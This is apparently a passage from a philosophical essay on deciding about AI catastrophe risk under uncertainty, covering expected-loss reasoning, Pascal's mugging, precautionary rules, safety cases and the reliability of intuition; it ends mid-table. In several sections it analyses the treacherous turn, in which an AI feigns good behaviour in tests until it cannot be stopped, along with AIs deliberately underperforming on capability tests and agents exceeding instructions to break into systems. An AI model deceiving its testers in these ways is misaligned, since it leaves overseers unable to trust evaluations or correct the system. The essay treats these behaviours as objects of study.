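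A short undated essay, *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, recommends even milder measures. It argues that AI will probably bring very rapid change, that people find rapid change hard to steer, and that the result could therefore be very bad for humanity. It puts no probability on this outcome and describes its attitude as "deep agnosticism". It recommends understanding the technology as deeply as possible, keeping the peace, upholding the rule of law, and having institutions that can respond sensibly to surprises. These recommendations don't depend on a probability, because most people would want these things even if AI were harmless. The essay doesn't support a ban, which would mean giving up a great deal if AI were harmless.

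### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Multiplying probabilities by losses can also lead to absurd choices. Suppose a stranger asks the engineer for $10 and threatens to kill 10^20 people by magic if she refuses. She puts the chance that he is telling the truth at one in 10^15. Paying him would then save 100,000 lives on average, so by this rule she should pay. If she lowers the probability, he can name a larger number. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is enough reason to believe in God.

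Most people would sooner reject the rule than hand over the money. This is a Moorean shift, and the domain argument doesn't undermine it, because people have plenty of experience with strangers who lie to get money.

At a credence of 1.76%, the stakes argument for AI doesn't rely on multiplying a minuscule probability by enormous stakes, as Pascal's mugging does. If it did, it would be a bad argument. Chappell compares the risk of dying in a global catastrophe to the small risk of dying in a car crash, which people sensibly guard against by wearing seat belts. Even the skeptics' 0.12% is far larger than the probability that a stranger has magical powers. But the argument can become a mugging when someone responds to every doubt about the probability by adding more future people to the stakes. It can also become one when a single donor considers how much her own gift would lower the risk,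 since the reduction may be one part in billions even if the risk itself is large.

Several methods can stop tiny probabilities of disaster from dominating a decision, but each has a drawback. One is to limit how bad any outcome can be, much as Jones's ceiling limits how good a year of life can be. A small enough probability of disaster then always matters less than a definite loss. But someone who sets the limit at ten billion deaths has to say that killing a trillion people would be no worse than killing ten billion. Another method is to ignore any probability at or below some level, such as one in a million. But a society could then take a million separate gambles, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and ignore the risk of every one, even though its overall chance of dying out would be about 63%.

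It is simpler to count only people alive now. Jones's case for spending on safety does this, and still supports large sums when the risk is around 1%. At $10 million a life, lowering a person's chance of death by one in a billion is worth one cent, so a tiny probability justifies only a small budget. Leaving out future people is a serious moral decision that many people would reject. But a stakes argument for AI safety can work without counting them, provided that the person making it doesn't think the risk is tiny and the money does some good.

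### Acting on a risk without believing in it

Buying fire insurance doesn't make a homeowner more convinced that her house will burn down. Likewise, the engineer can pay for AI safety research and keep her 1% credence, because the calculation already multiplies that credence by the size of the loss. If she first raises her credence to 5% because extinction would be so terrible, she counts the loss twice and overstates the benefit of protection fivefold.

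People who want to persuade others have a motive to make this mistake on purpose. One reader commenting on Chappell's agnosticism observed that people tend either to exaggerate small probabilities or to ignore them, so anyone who wants the public to take AI risk seriously may be tempted to inflate the numbers. He wasn't sure whether that would be manipulation or a helpful nudge. Either way, the inflated number wouldn't be evidence about AI.

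How much the stakes can justify depends on the measure. To support safety research, the engineer needs to believe only that it lowers the risk on balance and that her credence is high enough for the savings to cover the price. To support a delay, she also has to believe that people will use the time to learn something or make the technology safer, that rivals won't build it first, and that the improvement outweighs the lives lost during the delay. A permanent ban is harder to justify. In the two-period example, never building is the best choice above a risk of about 9% if waiting would teach nothing, and above about 15% if it would expose half of the unsafe systems. If waiting would expose them all, never building is not the best choice at any risk below 100%. A larger loss would lower both thresholds, and a larger benefit, such as Bostrom's 1,400-year lives, would raise them.

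## Whether precaution can decide without probabilities

Calculations about stakes need a probability, or at least a range, and an agnostic whose range is very wide may not be able to decide what to do from them. She may then turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has shown that a serious harm is likely. These rules seem to offer guidance even when she can't trust any probability estimate.

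### Three rules for one decision

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to train a system much more capable than any before it, and nobody can say how likely people are to lose control of it.

The mildest rule comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this rule, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The declaration is about the environment, but people have applied the idea much more widely. If the company follows the rule, it can't refuse to pay for better monitoring just because nobody has proved the system dangerous, but it doesn't have to cancel the training run. It may not even have to pay for the monitoring, because it can't tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how much harm the measure would prevent.

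A treaty drafted by Yudkowsky and Soares goes much further. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clause under which countries would ban work that materially advances toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". The clause makes uncertainty a reason for a ban, but only uncertainty about when superintelligence would arrive. The treaty assumes that superintelligence would be dangerous, so someone who is agnostic about that can't use its reasoning.

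A stronger rule puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts the Rio Declaration with the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which places this burden on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. Under this rule, the company may not train its system until it has shown that doing so is safe. If nobody knows whether it is safe, the company can't show that it is, so the agnostic can decide against training without supplying a probability.

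The company will ask how much it has to prove, though, and the answer is likely to involve a probability. If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without doing anything dangerous, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that it behaves dangerously in fewer than about one in 1,000 trials. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without dangerous behavior. Both results apply only to conditions like those of the trials.

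The third rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a safe system would be worth 10, a dangerous one would be worth −100, and holding off would be worth zero. Training could end at −100 and holding off can't end below zero, so under maximin the company should hold off. Because the rule ignores probabilities, this is true even if the chance of danger is one in a trillion. For the same reason, maximin would rule out crossing a road to post a letter, since the worst outcome is being killed by a car.

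Rivals make the rule harder to apply. Suppose a rival will train its own system if the company holds off, and that whoever trains first determines what happens to everyone:

| Choice | Both systems would be safe | Only the company's would be dangerous | Only the rival's would be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 | −100 | 10 |
| Hold off | 9 | 9 | −100 |

Both options now have a worst outcome of −100, so maximin doesn't favor either. A common refinement breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, which are 10 for training and 9 for holding off. A rule that people adopt out of caution therefore recommends training for a slightly larger benefit, regardless of which company's system is more likely to be dangerous. If both companies agreed to hold off, neither system would exist and the −100 in the bottom row would disappear, so maximin would favor the agreement.

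### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong versions of the principle fail because such a principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against unproven risks forbids them all.

His objection fits AI well. Training the system might lead to catastrophe, but holding off might deprive people of cures or let a careless rival get ahead, and whoever enforced a worldwide ban might abuse that power. If the company has to prove that training is safe, someone can demand that those who want it to wait prove that waiting is safe.

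Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems helpful only to people who consider some risks and ignore others. The engineer might think first of the lost cures, while her colleague thinks of an AI that nobody can switch off. Both could then appeal to precaution and reach opposite conclusions.

This objection doesn't apply to the Rio Declaration, because the declaration doesn't forbid anything. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein notes that the strong version, unlike the weak one, isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage. This suggests repairing the strong version by applying it only to catastrophes. Most drawbacks of waiting, such as a year of slower economic growth, would then no longer count because they aren't catastrophes. Some would still count, such as a rival's dangerous system or an engineered plague that AI might have stopped.

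### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a more careful repair in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He accepts that maximin is absurd as a general rule and would use it only when certain conditions hold, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. The people deciding have no reliable information about how probable the outcomes are, or good reason to discount heavily what they have.
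2. They care relatively little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they would reject could have outcomes that they can't accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

These conditions allow people to cross the road, because people know roughly how rare accidents are. It is less clear whether the conditions allow anyone to train a superhuman AI.

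An agnostic will say that the first condition holds. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to stating this condition when they argue against using extinction forecasts in policy, although they use the point to oppose restrictions. Someone who considers 0.1% to 5% a reasonable range, as Chappell does for all existential risks together, has more to base a decision on, and should use that range if she trusts it.

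The second condition is the hardest to meet. Jones's models suggest that people in rich countries may gain fairly little from becoming even richer, but a patient with an incurable disease cares a great deal about a cure. The Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2025 statement against superintelligence, has a partial answer. Its *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* argues that AI tools could help humanity flourish and solve its most pressing problems, so giving up superintelligence wouldn't mean giving up AI. If ordinary AI tools could cure the patient, she would lose much less without superintelligence. People can at least test what such tools do, though nobody knows whether they could do everything a superhuman system might.

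The condition also assumes that the cautious option guarantees a minimum outcome. A company that holds off alone can't guarantee one, because a rival may go ahead, but a binding agreement among all the developers might.

Human extinction clearly satisfies the third condition. But an answer to Sunstein must also show that the cautious option is free of comparable disasters. That is hard to show for a permanent worldwide ban, which someone would have to enforce for centuries while other dangers remained.

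Gardiner's rule therefore best fits a short delay that all the leading developers accept. Such a delay would postpone the benefits by some months, and it is hard to think of a realistic way it could end in catastrophe. But people likely to die during those months may care a lot about the benefits they would miss. People who invoke precaution against AI usually want much more than such a delay.

### Which threats are realistic

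Without the fourth condition, anyone could defeat the case for a precaution by inventing a catastrophe it might cause. For example, someone could claim that hostile aliens are coming and will destroy any planet without a superhuman AI to defend it. Nobody can disprove this, and the worst case under a ban on superhuman AI would then be as bad as anything the ban prevents.

The engineer could dismiss the aliens as absurd, but her first reaction to the book about AI risk was that a computer program killing everyone was absurd too. If that reaction decides which threats are realistic, the rule depends on an intuition that the domain argument discounts. Her colleague's sense that the danger is obvious can't settle the question either. They could agree to call a threat realistic if its probability is above one in 10,000, but then they would need to estimate that probability, which precaution was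 supposed to make unnecessary.

Explicit criteria might help. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a dangerous capability if the risk it creates is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards did not yet, so OpenAI put them in a separate research category. An AI might well need these abilities to escape human control. People still have to judge what is plausible, and an agnostic will object to "measurable", because she turned to precaution after finding that she couldn't measure the threat.

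Another approach is to ask whether the main steps of the threat have already happened in some form. AI agents have exceeded their instructions and broken into other organizations' systems, but nobody has seen anything like the alien fleet. Deciding that a threat is realistic also takes less judgment than estimating its probability. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate thought catastrophe this century very unlikely, but even they saw a substantial risk from AI in the longer run, so they could hardly call the subject far-fetched.

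So intuition is still needed, but for an easier judgment. The drawback is that much more depends on each judgment. In a calculation of expected loss, if the engineer lowers her credence from 1% to 0.1%, precautions become worth a tenth as much to her. Under Gardiner's rule, the worst case determines her decision as long as she thinks the threat is realistic, and is ignored if she stops thinking so. An unreliable judgment could therefore do a lot of damage when it is unclear whether a threat is realistic.

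Barrett and colleagues suggest a more modest use for feelings. They want people who approve AI systems to record any unease about the safety argument and then look for its source, such as an unexamined assumption or an awkward fact that someone played down. If the unease remains after the search, they treat it as an objection that needs an answer. The engineer could treat her sense that the argument for catastrophe is absurd as a reason to examine that argument more closely, but not as proof that it is wrong.

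### Who has to prove what

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. A commenter under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cited a poll in which 64% of respondents wanted proof before anyone develops superhuman AI, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

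The first condition puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. The prohibition stays as long as scientists remain divided, whereas the Korea Times editorial took much the same division as a reason for calm. Some agnostics think nothing could ever settle whether superintelligence is safe. If they are right, a prohibition that lasts until scientists agree would be permanent.

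The demand for public support is different because it doesn't depend on danger. The public could refuse a system even if every scientist agreed that it was safe. The demand is therefore independent of any probability, but agnosticism about the danger also gives no particular reason to accept the demand.

OpenAI has accepted a burden of proof for a smaller decision. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long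 used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation is a false alarm. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who would continue, so nobody has to estimate how likely the alert is to be real. That is sensible when an unnecessary pause does much less harm than a break-in.

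In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. Later that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers in general should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its system more dangerous without reaching a threshold that requires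 it to demonstrate safeguards.

It also matters who judges the proof. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes OpenAI's training guidelines, which call for approval by a research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and members of the technical staff. He doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. All these people work for OpenAI or oversee it, whereas the Wingspread Statement requires an open and democratic process that includes anyone who might be affected. Others want outside judges. Mowshowitz reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in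 November for a law requiring risk assessments and independent testing.

Some object to such a burden. Sunstein calls the strong precautionary principle "literally paralyzing", and would presumably say the same of any rule that forbids training until someone has proved it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit other people's freedom. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for models below a significant capability threshold, though it expected stronger systems to need international inspection. Its reason was that the risks of systems at the time "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies", which was at least partly an appeal to intuition about systems that people could already use and observe.

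Mowshowitz makes a narrower point, that the right amount of expected damage from training is, "in important senses, not zero". He would accept some interference with other people's systems if OpenAI could easily afford to pay for the harm and did pay. He quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks companies should train only if they can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. Mowshowitz's argument works for ordinary damage, where the victims can collect compensation afterward. He acknowledges that it doesn't extend to unlimited damage, and nobody could pay compensation for human extinction. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether a particular training run could cause damage of that kind.

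### Evidence about a system that doesn't exist

A company that has to justify a system before building it can't offer tests of that system. Barrett and colleagues describe what it could offer instead:

| The system | Available evidence | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exists, and people can test it directly | Measurements of the system itself | Whether the answer is right |
| Exists, but nobody can test it fully | Limited tests, and experience with similar systems | Part of the answer, with some doubt left over |
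| Doesn't exist yet, but is of a known kind | Earlier systems, tests of components, and mature theory | Whether the argument is reasonable, given precedent and theory |
| Is unlike anything before it | Analogies, base rates from comparable transitions, and theoretical arguments | The quality of the reasoning and of the process that produced agreement |

They put the superintelligence described in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the last row. A safety case for it would have to rely mostly on the sort of analogies, base rates and structural arguments that the engineer and her colleague already disagree about. Requiring one could still be useful, because the company would have to state its assumptions and answer objections, but it wouldn't produce a new kind of evidence.

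People who want a ban would have the same difficulty if the burden of proof were theirs. Barrett and colleagues formalized the book's argument for catastrophe and suspected that nobody could dismiss every significant objection to it. They also found that the book argues much less fully that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now, though its proposal needs both claims.

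If neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses. An agnostic who adopts a burden of proof therefore decides the question when she chooses which side bears it. She might assign it to the company because the company would impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, or to the advocates of a ban because they would restrict what others may do. These are moral reasons, and she can hold either without a view about how likely catastrophe is.

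Barrett and colleagues recommend changing the decision so that better evidence becomes available. They tried this with an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent throughout its business. They couldn't construct an adequate safety case for that, so they limited the agent to product development, added safeguards, and replaced the decision to deploy it with a smaller decision to invest in further controls and evidence. An AI developer could similarly try to justify only its next training run, for a system slightly more capable than its last. That decision would belong in the third row of the table, where licensing authorities routinely make high-stakes decisions about designs that nobody has built yet.

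This is roughly what OpenAI's run-by-run safety cases would do, and it is more practical than asking for proof that superhuman AI in general is safe. But a company could take 20 small steps and end up with a very different system. The colleague would say that earlier systems are a good guide only while people can still correct them, so the first system able to resist correction belongs in the last row, even if it is only slightly more capable than its predecessor. The safety team in the robotics exercise recorded a related worry. If AI systems can deliberately do badly on capability tests, the company may keep postponing the decision to deploy, and eventually have to decide without knowing whether the system is safe.

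## Whether the argument against intuition proves too much

According to the domain argument, intuitions about superhuman AI deserve less weight because no experience with similar cases trained them. But people often judge unfamiliar things correctly. If unfamiliarity alone disqualified a judgment, the engineer's colleague would have to give up many judgments he wants to keep. That would give him reason to suspect a mistake in the argument, just as the schoolchild suspects one in the proof that 1 equals 2.

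### Forecasts of AI's benefits

Suppose the colleague thinks that superhuman AI would cure most diseases if people could control it. He has no more experience of superhuman medicine than the engineer has of superhuman hostility, so his sense that the cures are obvious deserves no more weight than her sense that catastrophe is absurd.

This objection is correct, but it shows only that the domain argument applies more widely than he noticed. He can accept that and trust his hopes less. The objection is a bigger problem for someone who dismisses fears of AI as science fiction and then cites the long lives AI would bring as a reason to hurry. Bostrom's calculation needs only a 1% chance of very long lives to justify a large gamble, but even that 1% estimate needs some basis.

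Some parts of a forecast of benefits are also easier to judge than others. Researchers know how to test whether a drug works and could test one designed by a superhuman AI. Their experience with drugs is much less useful for judging whether people would still be in charge once such an AI existed.

### Forecasts about other new technologies

Every new technology is unfamiliar in some respect. Yet before a bridge is built, its designers can usually predict whether it will stand, so an argument that ruled out such predictions would be a bad one.

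In *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri consider an argument of nearly the same form about judgments of what would have happened if things had been different. Natural selection rewarded people for making these judgments well when the difference was small, so perhaps nobody should trust such judgments when the difference is large. They reply that the same reasoning would undermine arithmetic, because it would give people no reason to trust their judgments about large primes. Anyone who distrusts judgment in a particular domain therefore needs a special reason, beyond the fact that a narrow range of cases shaped it.

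We can explain why skill in arithmetic extends to new cases. If one 20-digit number ends in 3 and another ends in 7, their product ends in 1. A schoolchild can know this even if nobody has multiplied them, because the rule for last digits doesn't depend on how long the numbers are. The equations for a bridge likewise hold for designs that nobody has built, within limits that engineers know.

So the colleague has to show that superhuman AI lacks whatever makes the engineer's sense of the absurd reliable about familiar things. He could point out that her sense of what machines can't do comes from machines that people could outthink and switch off, and that this might not be true of a superhuman AI. But that gives her a reason to doubt only the judgments that depend on people being able to outthink the machine or switch it off.

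### Whether the argument undermines itself

One premise of the domain argument is that nothing in people's experience is similar enough to superhuman AI. That is itself a judgment about superhuman AI. If all such judgments are unreliable, this one is too, and the argument seems to undermine its own premise.

But most of the argument's support concerns people, such as Kahneman's failed assessments of officer candidates, and anyone can check it. A traveler can know that she has never been to Greenland without knowing anything about the place. The essay *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* compares the brain to a flawed lens, and says that human brains, unlike mouse brains, can understand their own systematic errors and correct for them. People can use a flawed instrument to find its flaws without contradiction, as when they discover that an optical illusion has fooled their eyes by using the same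 eyes to read a ruler.

It is harder to check whether the differences between superhuman AI and familiar things matter. Here the argument does rely on the kind of judgment it attacks, which weakens it but does not refute it. Suppose it relied on nothing else. If intuitions about superhuman AI were fully reliable, the argument would succeed in showing that they deserve no weight. But if they deserved no weight, the argument would have no support, and there would be no reason to discount them. The only stable position would be to give them some weight, but less than full weight.

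A toy model shows how much weight intuitions about superhuman AI keep when the argument against them also relies on such intuitions. Let r be the weight they deserve, from 0 to 1, and let s be the share of the argument's support that comes from them. The argument then removes (1 − s) + sr of their weight, which leaves r = s − sr, so r = s/(1 + s). If all of the argument's support comes from such intuitions, they keep half their weight. If a quarter does, they keep a fifth, and if a tenth does, they keep an eleventh. So the engineer can't restore her intuition to full weight by pointing out that her colleague also used a little intuition.

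### Skeptical theism and the treacherous turn

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher finds a similar problem in the case for alarm. His comparison begins with the problem of evil. A god who was perfectly good, all-knowing and all-powerful would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. Philosophers call any other suffering gratuitous. In an example from the philosopher William Rowe, a deer suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. The suffering seems gratuitous, so some philosophers infer that it probably is, which would be evidence that no such god exists.

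Skeptical theists say humans can't make this inference. People know of some goods and evils, and of some connections between them, but have no good reason to think these are representative of all there are. God may have a reason that no human could grasp.

Danaher thinks Nick Bostrom argues in the same way in *Superintelligence* (2014). Some critics of Bostrom propose keeping a new AI in a closed environment, testing it many times, and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bostrom answers that a system with unfriendly goals might behave well to be let out, and act on those goals only when people could no longer stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn.

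| | Skeptical theism | The treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that critics attack | God exists | Superhuman AI could bring catastrophe |
| What people observe | Suffering that seems pointless | An AI that seems benevolent |
| Inference that defenders reject | The suffering is pointless | The AI is benevolent |
| Their reason | God may have purposes beyond human understanding | The AI may have plans beyond human understanding |

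Bostrom's position differs from skeptical theism in some ways. God is supposed to be as intelligent and powerful as anything could be, and to have created everything, while an AI would only be far more capable than people. Skeptical theists also reject an inference from apparent evil, while Bostrom rejects one from apparent good. Danaher thinks the similarity remains despite these differences. He considers whether Bostrom means something milder, which would allow enough testing to reassure Bostrom eventually, but sees little sign of it. Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling AI and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly.

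### How the skepticism spreads

Critics of skeptical theism say that its defenders can't confine their doubts to the problem of evil. Suppose a woman walking in the woods finds a small child tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. Almost everyone would say she should free the child and call an ambulance. But if she is a skeptical theist, for all she knows some greater good requires this suffering, and helping would prevent that good. The philosopher Scott Sehon argues that such a theist "should be the victim of moral paralysis" and should have no confidence in any of her moral judgments.

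Erik Wielenberg similarly argues that if God can have unknown reasons for allowing a child to suffer, God can also have unknown reasons for deceiving people, so believers can't trust God's word on the grounds that a good god wouldn't lie. Robert Lovering goes further. He says every argument for God's existence relies on some claim about what God would or wouldn't do, and skeptical theists can no longer justify such claims. Defenders of skeptical theism have replied to the charge of moral paralysis, and Danaher takes no side on whether they succeed.

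He concedes that doubts about AI can't spread as widely, since someone who distrusts every AI system can still help an injured child. But he thinks the doubts spread a long way among AI systems. A sufficiently capable system might hide its abilities as well as its goals, so anyone who takes the treacherous turn seriously has to wonder whether some existing system is dangerous. His examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson.

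A version of Lovering's charge also applies to AI. The structural argument relies on claims that a superhuman AI would, for example, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Danaher quotes the engineer Kevin Warwick, who says that such a machine would be "thinking in dimensions you can't conceive of". Someone who takes that literally has no grounds for predicting that the machine would gather resources.

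The colleague can avoid the problem by making the weaker claim that he knows roughly what a superhuman AI would want, though nobody could confirm it by watching the system behave. This is consistent, but he then needs good grounds for his claims about its goals, and he has already given up one of the main ways to check them.

### An absurd idea or a reason for more alarm

Danaher draws two opposed conclusions. One is that the treacherous turn may commit people to absurd beliefs, in which case they should abandon or revise the idea. It forces them to doubt inferences that engineers make constantly and, so far, fairly successfully. He also compares it to Hume's argument that past sunrises can't show that the sun will rise tomorrow, which people don't need to refute before planning their next day. If people should treat the treacherous turn the same way, they can go on testing AI systems carefully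 and trusting the results, though AI might still be dangerous for other reasons.

The comparison with Hume is weak. Hume's argument applies equally to all predictions from experience, but the treacherous turn is a specific reason to doubt predictions based on an AI system's test results, because the system might pass a test by recognizing what the testers want. We don't have this reason to doubt predictions about the sun, which doesn't respond to what astronomers want. Similarly, a manager can suspect that an employee works hard only when she is in the room without doubting all predictions from experience.

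Danaher's other conclusion is that Bostrom isn't worried enough. If people should take such remote possibilities seriously, they should shut down all AI research now and hope that no existing system is already dangerous. The benefits of AI wouldn't justify continuing, since a system that helped people for years might still harm them in the end. Danaher adds that people have more reason to be suspicious of an AI than of God. If God created and sustains everything, then everything people see is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas tests in an artificial environment provide much less evidence of an AI's.

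Danaher does not choose between the two conclusions. The first appeals to common sense, and the second depends on plausible claims about how to reason about a being with such powers. He thinks the choice depends on what standard people should use for claims about what a superintelligence could or would do, which he calls the modal standard. He says that participants in the debate still have to settle this.

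People may not have to choose between his conclusions, because tests can be partly informative. Suppose the engineer gives a 10% probability to a new system being dangerous and thinks that any safe system would pass its tests. If a fifth of dangerous systems would also pass by concealing their goals, a pass lowers her probability to about 2.2%. More tests of the same kind won't lower it further if the same systems would pass those too. If every dangerous system would pass, her probability stays at 10%.

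However, it doesn't rise above 10%, because the possibility of deception is only an undercutting defeater. To conclude that all research should stop, she would also need either a high initial credence or stakes high enough to justify stopping at a low one.

The share of dangerous systems that could pass also depends on how capable they are. Nobody had good reason to think that Watson could deceive its developers, so its good behavior was informative in a way that a superhuman system's might not be. People can therefore dismiss the suspicion about Watson as absurd and still take the treacherous turn seriously for more capable systems.

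### Van Inwagen's limit

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen had already proposed a way to limit doubts of this kind in "Modal Epistemology" (1998). He thinks people know a lot about what could have happened in matters close to ordinary life, such as that a table could have been two feet to the left of where it was, or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. He thinks they also know that some things are impossible, such as a liquid wine bottle. But he thinks nobody can know, without something like divine revelation, whether there could be a perfect being, a mind without a body, or vast suffering that has no explanation.

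He compares this to judging distances. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains that people in prescientific times judged the distance of nearby things well, but were just as confident about the distance of the Sun and Moon, which they got badly wrong.

One problem is that people can't imagine remote possibilities in enough detail. If you picture a scientist at a Nobel ceremony holding up what he says is transparent iron, the scene would look the same if he were holding glass and the ceremony were a joke. To imagine transparent iron itself, you would have to fill in the physics that makes it transparent.

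Many pictures of superhuman AI don't include what would make the system obey or rebel. One person imagines an AI that cures diseases while humans remain in charge, and another imagines machines among the ruins of a city. Without that missing detail, neither picture is much evidence about what would happen. Van Inwagen also warns against assuming that something is possible because nobody has found a contradiction in it.

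His limit doesn't apply directly to AI, because he is writing about metaphysical possibility, or what could have been the case in the broadest sense. *The Epistemology of Modality*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, distinguishes this from physical possibility, which excludes faster-than-light travel, and from technological possibility, which excludes a trip from Rome to New York in under three hours. Someone who rejects predictions of AI catastrophe may think only that it won't happen, not that it is metaphysically impossible.

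Van Inwagen also can't say exactly where people's knowledge stops. Vallicella points out in *Notes on van Inwagen on Modal Epistemology* that van Inwagen finds it mysterious how people know even about nearby possibilities. If we can't explain why a judgment is reliable for tables, it is hard to say how far beyond tables it remains reliable.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri argue that we should measure a possibility's distance from the actual world rather than from everyday life. Science textbooks describe many situations that never occur and have nothing to do with daily life, yet people know that these are possible. The philosopher Max Black imagined a universe containing only two identical metal spheres orbiting each other. This is very remote from daily life, but people can work out how the spheres would behave under the actual laws of nature. Working this out is much harder if the laws are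 different too. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri think remote possibilities are generally harder to know about, but they don't conclude that these are unknowable, because people should also be humble about what can be known.

For AI, this suggests asking how much of what people already know would still apply. Greek astronomers, for example, eventually used geometry to get the Moon's distance roughly right, though they couldn't judge it by eye. An argument can answer a question that intuition can't if people have tested the argument's rules on familiar cases. This helps the colleague only where his structural argument resembles geometry, and several of its steps are analogies.

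### Weinberg's limit

Jonathan Weinberg's "How to Challenge Intuitions Empirically Without Risking Skepticism" (2007) proposes testing instead whether people can detect and correct the errors of a source of evidence. He calls a source "hopeful" to the extent that they can. Perrin, in *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard*, lists the four marks Weinberg looks for in a source: other sources confirm its results, those results agree across people and occasions, people can tell when conditions are bad for it, and scientists can explain how it works. Eyesight does well because people can touch what they see, they usually agree about it, they notice when a room is dark, and scientists understand a good deal about eyes.

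Intuition about superhuman AI does badly on all four. Nobody can compare it with the behavior of such a system. People's intuitions conflict, and their estimates can remain far apart after months of discussion. The engineer gets no warning, as she would from a room going dark, when her thoughts move from office software to superhuman AI. Nobody has a well-tested theory of why catastrophe seems absurd to her and obvious to someone else.

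This test doesn't undermine arithmetic, because Weinberg counts mathematical and logical intuitions as hopeful, since people regularly check them against one another. He is also willing to trust some intuitions about what justifies a belief, where people can appeal to something outside those intuitions. That helps answer the charge that the argument undermines itself, because psychologists can test the reliability of untrained intuitions by comparing them with outcomes.

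Weinberg's critics say that his test also proves too much. Perrin argues that eyesight fails it. A color-blind man sees a red fire engine as rusty brown, so people's eyes don't always agree, and any required level of agreement, such as 75%, would be arbitrary. People check their senses mainly with other senses, and they trusted their eyes long before anyone could explain how eyes work. Perrin also argues that Weinberg's own inferences rely on intuition. In *Intuitions, evidence and hopefulness* (2013), Brown concludes that philosophers who use surveys to challenge intuition haven't shown that their challenge applies to intuition in particular. *Some hope for intuitions* (2010) denies that a source has to be hopeful to provide evidence. Weinberg later agreed that his principle had been too strong.

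These objections are good ones against a rule that people should ignore any source that falls below some standard, but weaker against using Weinberg's four marks to decide how much to trust a source. The color-blind man can take a test, learn which colors he confuses, and ask someone else about those. Nobody can yet do anything comparable for intuitions about superhuman AI, which is a reason to give them less weight than eyesight, but not a reason to ignore them.

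### The graded domain argument

The domain argument does better if reliability comes in degrees and depends on the question:

1. A judgment is most reliable in cases like the ones in which people have tested it.
2. It becomes less reliable as a new case differs more from those in ways that matter to the judgment.
3. Superhuman AI differs from tested cases a little for some judgments and a great deal for others.
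4. So people should trust some judgments about superhuman AI much more than others.

Five examples show how much the answer can vary:

| Judgment about | Nearest tested cases | Why it might fail for superhuman AI | Loss of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Experiments in physics | Known laws might be incomplete | Very small |
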